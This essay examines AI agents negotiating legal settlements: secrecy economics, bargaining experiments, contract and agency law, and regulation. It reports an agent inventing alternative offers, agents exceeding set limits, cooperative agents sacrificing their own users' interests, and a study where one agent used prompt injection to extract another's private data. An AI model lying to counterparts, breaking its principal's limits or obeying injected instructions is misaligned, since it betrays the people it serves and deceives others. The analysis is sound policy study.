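People who had no part in a settlement can also learn from it. Suppose a faulty heater has burned two people, and the first would settle for $100,000. If the second learns of that figure, they conclude that the manufacturer expected to lose in court, and they get $15,000 more in their own settlement. The manufacturer would therefore pay up to $15,000 for secrecy. If it splits that amount evenly with the first plaintiff, the case settles confidentially for $107,500. The manufacturer and the first plaintiff each gain $7,500, and the second plaintiff loses $15,000 without knowing it.

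Daughety and Reinganum modeled this kind of bargain in *Hush Money* (1999). In the heater example, if a trial would reveal as much as a public settlement, secrecy also makes the first case more likely to settle, because the $15,000 adds to what the two sides gain by avoiding court. But secrecy works best when manufacturers ask for it routinely. If they asked for it only after paying a lot, a later claimant could treat confidentiality as a sign of a large payment.

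Insurers have another reason to hide payments on weak claims. Suppose a claim has almost no chance in court, but defending it would cost $20,000 and the claimant would take $5,000. Paying saves the insurer $15,000. If news of the payment attracts three similar claims and the insurer pays those too, the $15,000 saving disappears. An insurer with a reputation for fighting weak claims would receive fewer of them, but it may have to spend $20,000 several times to earn that reputation.

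Software could make this problem worse. If an insurer automatically paid any claim under $6,000, claimants' agents could easily discover the rule by probing, and they can send weak demands at almost no cost. Insurers' software might also identify weak claims sooner and refuse them. Insurance Thought Leadership notes that cheaper evaluation might instead make insurers more willing to pay small sums quickly. It reports no published evidence that automated screening has changed these settlements.

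A large database can reveal a pattern in settlements even when each one is confidential. CLARA Analytics trains its models on millions of closed claims from the insurers it serves, according to Insurance Thought Leadership, and EvenUp has pooled settlements from plaintiffs' firms. Suppose a database holds 200 settlements with one insurer for similar injuries. If 60 of them are between $105,000 and $107,000 and none is higher, the insurer probably has a ceiling near $107,000, and a law firm can see this without making any test demands. An insurer can find a law firm's usual minimum in the same way. When both sides have such data, confidentiality mainly keeps the information from claimants who bargain alone.

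### Is secrecy always better?

Openness can prevent some failures, but Erdogan and colleagues found that giving agents more information can also stop them from reaching deals. In their double auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one secret, final price. In one version, the agents knew who valued the item most and whose costs were lowest, but not the amounts. In the other, they knew every value and cost.

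With exact figures, Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 64.1% of the possible gains, down from 94.6% with rankings alone. Grok 4.7 fell from 97.4% to 62.1%, and GPT-5.1 only from 98.9% to 91.0%. Nine of the ten models did worse overall. The auction still matched buyers and sellers who could profit from trading, but sellers asked for more and most models' buyers offered less, so their prices no longer met. In a settlement where both sides know the range is $80,000 to $120,000, the plaintiff might demand $115,000 and the insurer might offer $85,000, and they would end up in court.

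The same information had a different effect when two agents could bargain back and forth. To measure both agreement and fairness, Erdogan and colleagues used the score

4*s*(1 − *s*)

where *s* is one side's share of the surplus. An even split scores 1, an 80–20 split scores 0.64, and no deal scores 0. When talks could last six messages, telling both agents the exact limits, instead of only that a deal was possible, raised the average score for seven models and lowered it for three.

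Grok 4.7's score fell the most, from 0.71 to 0.17, even though its agents reached agreement in 100% of talks instead of 80%. Every deal in this game captures the whole surplus, so disclosure made Grok's bargaining more efficient, but also much less equal. A score of 0.17 corresponds to a split of about 96 to 4, or about $38,200 and $1,800 of the $40,000 surplus in the running example.

The side that makes the offer usually benefits from this inequality. When talks allowed only one offer and one answer, GPT-5.1 sellers with full information got 97.3% of the surplus if they made the offer and 0.4% if they answered it. An injured person whose agent got 0.4% would gain $160 from settling. Longer talks reduced this advantage for most models. All the models ran at a low reasoning setting, so the results may not show how they would bargain at a higher one.

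Disclosure helped most when there was little to divide. Erdogan and colleagues also paired different models with each other, and all six combinations scored higher with full information when the surplus was small. Negotiations over a small surplus can easily fail because each side may demand more than the whole surplus without realizing it. When the surplus was large, the three pairs that included GPT-5.1 scored lower with full information.

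Exact information also helped when a deal had many parts. In a separate experiment, agents swapped goods they valued differently. With ten types of goods, knowing the other side's exact values raised the total gain for nine of the ten models. GPT-5.1's total gain rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum. Exact information might also help parties negotiate a settlement that covers payment dates, future medical care and confidentiality, because each side can give up terms that matter more to the other.

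The parties could also give their information to a neutral mediator instead of to each other. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with four models. One copy of a model proposed a trade, and two other copies accepted or rejected it. With exact values, the mediator came close to the largest possible total gain, while agents that negotiated directly did better with rankings alone. But the researchers gave the mediator the true values. Real parties would have to supply their own, and would have the same reasons to shade them as in blind bidding.

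*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) also puts a language model in a neutral role, but has it learn each side's interests from a short conversation. Eidenmüller has independently proposed a similar role for AI, the "Contract Embellisher." Such a mediator could suit a plaintiff with overdue rent who would take less money for a quick payment. Telling the insurer directly might lead to that trade, but it would also suggest that the plaintiff needs the money soon. In Liu's simulation, once an agent had revealed a weakness such as a deadline, the other side conceded at most half of the plaintiff's possible gain. A mediator could propose the quick payment without explaining why, though an insurer that saw such proposals often enough would learn what they usually mean.

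## Who is bound by a deal that two machines make, and who answers for how it was reached?

A mediator only proposes terms, but a negotiating agent may also be able to accept them. After its market for used goods, Anthropic wrote that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet." In response, Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* asked what legal status an agreement has when no human signed off on it. For about 25 years, American law has allowed such an agreement to be an ordinary binding contract. The law is much less clear about how well an agent must serve its principal.

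### How software makes a contract

Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under *Section 14*, Massachusetts's version of the key rule, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions." The Act applies only when both parties have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their behavior. Sending an agent to negotiate would be strong evidence of that agreement.

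The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 (the *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter of the U.S. Code) also applies in New York. Under the Act, courts cannot reject a contract solely because electronic agents made it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. TinyFish points out that the Act does not specify what makes an action attributable. The Uniform Act fills most of this gap by treating software as a tool, so people answer for what their software does. A company that programs a computer to order parts when stock runs low has placed those orders, even if none of its employees saw them.

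The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law takes a similar approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. Under the text and guide from UNCITRAL (2025), the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose action a system's action counts as. Otherwise, it counts as the action of the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. Courts can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A claimant who switches on a company's agent, sets its limit and collects the money would probably count as the person who used it, even though the company runs the software.

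### An agent accepts too little

Suppose the plaintiff in the running example tells an agent never to accept less than $80,000. The insurer offers $70,000, and the agent accepts. A trial would have been worth $80,000 to the plaintiff after costs, so the mistake costs the plaintiff at least $10,000 on average. The insurer pays $50,000 less than the $120,000 it would have been willing to pay.

The plaintiff might argue that the agent had no authority to accept. That argument is weak if the insurer never saw the limit. Under ordinary agency law, a principal who lets someone appear to have authority generally can't escape a deal by pointing to a secret instruction. Electronic-transactions law doesn't help the plaintiff either, because it treats the agent's acceptance as the plaintiff's own act.

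A human lawyer's mistake might be easier to undo. In many states, hiring a lawyer does not by itself authorize the lawyer to settle, so a client who never approved the $70,000 may be able to get out of the deal. A plaintiff who relies on software could have less protection, unless courts extend that rule to it.

The plaintiff could also argue that the acceptance was a mistake. The Uniform Act lets people cancel, but only for errors they make themselves while dealing with the other side's software. If a plaintiff typed $7,000 instead of $70,000 into an insurer's chatbot, and the chatbot gave no chance to correct it, the plaintiff could cancel by promptly telling the insurer and returning the money unused. An error by the plaintiff's own agent falls under the general law of mistake. Courts usually release a party from its own mistake only if the other side caused it or had reason to know of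 it, or if enforcing the deal would be grossly unfair. A $70,000 settlement looks ordinary, so the insurer had no reason to suspect a mistake.

UNCITRAL's rule for unexpected actions, which countries can choose to adopt, would probably not help either. The plaintiff would have to show that they could not reasonably have expected the agent to accept $70,000, and that the insurer knew or should have known this. Even the first condition might not be met, because agents have broken their limits in experiments. Under UNCITRAL's guide, information given to the user about the system can also affect what they could reasonably have expected, so a vendor's warning that its agent makes mistakes could weaken the plaintiff's case.

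It might not help if the agent had told the insurer that its client would never go below $80,000, because the insurer could reasonably have taken that for a bluff.

A Singapore case shows how hard it can be to prove that the other side knew about a mistake. In 2017, a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led to automated trades at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed them, and B2C2, the trading firm that had profited, sued. Singapore's highest court ruled for B2C2 in 2020. Because the programs had no knowledge of their own, the majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known, and found that the programmer had not known the other side would be trading by mistake. By that reasoning, the plaintiff would need evidence that someone at the insurer had set up its agent to exploit errors like this one.

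Small changes to the facts would change the result:

| What happened | Can the plaintiff undo the settlement? |
|---|---|
| The agent accepted $70,000, and the insurer had no reason to suspect an error | Probably not |
| The agent accepted $700 for the same injury | Probably, because the insurer should have noticed |
| The insurer's agent sent hidden instructions that made the plaintiff's agent accept | Probably, because the insurer's side caused the error |
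| The agents agreed on $70,000 "subject to the client's approval" | There is nothing to undo until the client approves |

If the settlement stands, the plaintiff can still try to recover the loss from the company that supplied the agent, and UNCITRAL's Model Law does not affect such claims. The company's terms of service may limit what it owes. The plaintiff would also need proof of the $80,000 instruction. To recover more than $10,000, the plaintiff would have to show that the insurer would have paid more than $80,000.

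Insurers normally also require the plaintiff to sign a release giving up the claim. The plaintiff may notice the error before signing, although the insurer could argue that the agents' agreement was already binding. After signing, it is usually too late to undo the settlement. In *When the Chatbot Reopens a Closed File*, Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that represents insurers, describes how Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in 2024 and later tried to reopen it with filings that ChatGPT had allegedly drafted. The court refused because changing her mind was not a valid reason to reopen it.

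### Duties written for human negotiators

Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, the client decides whether to settle. The lawyer must promptly tell the client about any settlement offer, unless the client has already said what would be acceptable or authorized the lawyer to decide. A client can therefore approve a range in advance, much as a user can set a limit for an AI agent.

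An agent's limit can go out of date. If new medical records raised the plaintiff's reservation value to $120,000, an agent with the old limit could still accept $90,000 without breaking its instructions. A competent lawyer would call the client before accepting, and an agent should likewise ask for new instructions when the evidence changes.

When two agents exchange a thousand offers in an afternoon, passing on every one would overwhelm the client. The client mainly needs to know the best offer so far and when it expires. The agent should also report any offer that trades money for something outside its instructions, such as a promise of confidentiality.

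The model rules also forbid lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact, but by convention they tolerate bluffing about what a client would accept. A lawyer whose client would take $80,000 may say that the client wants $110,000, but not that the client needs another operation if no doctor has recommended one. Language-model agents can make false statements of material fact without being told to, as o4-mini did when it invented alternative offers in the house-sale experiment.

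Fraud is harder to establish when a machine made the false statement, because a victim seeking damages usually has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring what a user knew or intended from the system's design and how the user deployed it, but left the matter to judges. Canceling the deal is easier, because American contract law generally lets a party cancel if it justifiably relied on a false statement about something material, even if the statement was an innocent mistake. An insurer that paid for a nonexistent operation might therefore cancel the settlement even if the plaintiff didn't know what the agent had told the insurer.

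Blaming the software is unlikely to help a company. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The bar's rules apply only to lawyers. Adjusters work under state claims-practices laws, which typically forbid insurers from misrepresenting relevant facts and require them to try in good faith to settle once fault is reasonably clear. In many states, only the regulator can enforce these laws. A claimant's software falls outside both sets of rules unless a lawyer is using it.

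Lawyers who use such software may have to tell their clients. According to Alston & Bird's *Insurance Insights* (2026), Illinois and Pennsylvania advise lawyers to disclose any use of AI, while the American Bar Association and some states require disclosure only in certain cases, such as when AI influences a significant decision. Accepting a settlement is surely a significant decision.

### Does an agent for consumers practice law?

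States bar anyone without a law license from practicing law, which generally includes advising people on their rights and negotiating legal claims for them, though the exact definitions vary. An agent that values a claim, argues with the insurer about fault and accepts a figure does much of what an injury lawyer does, while one that asks for an offer and leaves the decision to the user does less. During 2026, Mighty's website began to describe its agent more like the second kind, which may reduce the company's legal risk, whatever the reason for the change.

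The lawsuit *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* could clarify part of the question. Nippon, the insurer that had settled with Dela Torre, accuses OpenAI of practicing law without a license because ChatGPT allegedly advised her and drafted more than 60 filings. Nippon cites an earlier Illinois case about a website that generated personalized demand letters to insurers. It wants about $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts words, and that only licensed lawyers can bring this kind of claim. According to Houston Harbaugh, the court had not decided in July 2026 whether the case could go ahead. A ruling for Nippon would cover advice and drafting, but would not directly settle whether software may bargain.

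Calling an agent a tool makes its user responsible for the deal and helps the vendor argue that it owes the user none of a lawyer's duties. A client can sue a careless lawyer for malpractice and complain to the bar, but a user harmed by an agent's mistakes mostly has consumer-protection law and whatever rights the terms of service leave.

A strict ban would also have drawbacks. A person offered $6,000 for a small injury may not find a lawyer willing to take the case. Without an agent, that person would face the insurer's software alone.

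### What regulators and companies are doing

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states had issued a version by 2025. In it, regulators remind insurers that existing law, including the law on unfair claims practices, applies to decisions they make with AI. Regulators also expect insurers to have a written program for managing AI, check outside vendors' systems and keep records that regulators can request. The bulletin has no special rules for bargaining and does not cover claimants' agents. But a regulator could use it to ask how an insurer's agent arrived at $70,000, which a claimant could rarely find out without suing.

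That state role is under dispute. Alston & Bird report that the commissioners objected to a White House order on national AI policy because it might stop states from addressing risks in claims handling. Courts have allowed lawsuits accusing health insurers of letting algorithms replace the medical review the law requires.

The American Arbitration Association, which administers private arbitration, has had its own Legal Context Protocol since June 2026. A private protocol binds only those who agree to it. Such agreements can matter because UNCITRAL's Model Law lets parties decide in advance who bears the risk of an agent's unexpected actions, for example by accepting a platform's rules.

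The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while still respecting a fair outcome. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of that report, says Anthropic has explored having users sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The company is also considering how often an agent should check with its user, and how to make it wary of other agents but not paranoid. The information comes from unnamed people close to the company, and Anthropic declined to comment.

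One reason for the wariness is a study Colliander describes, by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, in which one agent tried to obtain another's private information by prompt injection. Prompt injection is text written to make a model follow the sender's instructions instead of its principal's. A human negotiator who tricked an opponent's assistant into handing over a confidential file would be in serious trouble, and agents need an equally clear rule.

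Anthropic's book market shows why fairness to the other side can conflict with loyalty to the agent's own user. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to help everyone get a book they liked. According to Colliander, the ruthless agents did only 0.02 better on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving from Anthropic's cheapest model to the more powerful Opus improved results by six times as much. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese account, reports that some cooperative agents knowingly took books their own users liked less so that everyone would get one. That is harmless with used books, but a lawyer who accepted $90,000 instead of $100,000 to be kind to the insurer would be betraying the client, unless the client had agreed.

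### Existing law or new rules?

There is a strong case for using existing contract law to decide whether a deal is binding. The person who chooses an agent and sets its limits can usually prevent an error more easily than the other side can. If plaintiffs could cancel any settlement below a private limit, insurers could never be sure they had a deal, and a plaintiff who regretted settling could invent a higher limit. Insurers would offer less as a result, as they would if plaintiffs had a cooling-off period. UNCITRAL also wanted to avoid separate contract rules for people and machines, which would be awkward to apply when a person negotiates half a deal and software finishes it.

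That argument is weaker for the duties between an agent's supplier and its user. Most people with an injury claim can't judge whether an agent is competent, and Anthropic's participants did not notice when they had the weaker model. According to Colliander, Anthropic's researchers compare agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price and pass licensing exams. They suggest that agents may need similar certification and a test of whether an agent has understood its client. For injury claims, such a test could include cases where the agent should refuse the offer or send the client to a lawyer.

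A limit enforced by a program outside the model would have blocked the $70,000 acceptance. The parties could also agree that no acceptance counts without a digital certificate from that program. The insurer would then know that the agent had authority, without learning the limit. Shopping agents already have something similar. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* lists several protocols for agent purchases, including Google's AP2, in which users sign digital mandates for what an agent may buy. Checking the limit doesn't show whether $81,000 is a poor settlement, so some deals would still need human approval.

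Logs would help to prove what went wrong. They should record the client's instructions, each offer and the model version, because rerunning a different version could give a different answer. The vendor usually controls these records, so requiring it to keep them and give the client a copy would change more than merely allowing logging. The log would also contain the client's limit, so the insurer should not see the log while talks continue.

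Requiring agents to disclose that they are machines would take little effort and would warn people to check surprising claims and ask for a human. California has restricted undisclosed bots since 2019, but its law covers deception meant to influence a sale or a vote, which may not include an injury settlement. But an opponent who knows it is dealing with a language model also knows that prompt injection might work. A disclosure rule would therefore be safer alongside a ban on using hidden instructions to manipulate the other side's agent.
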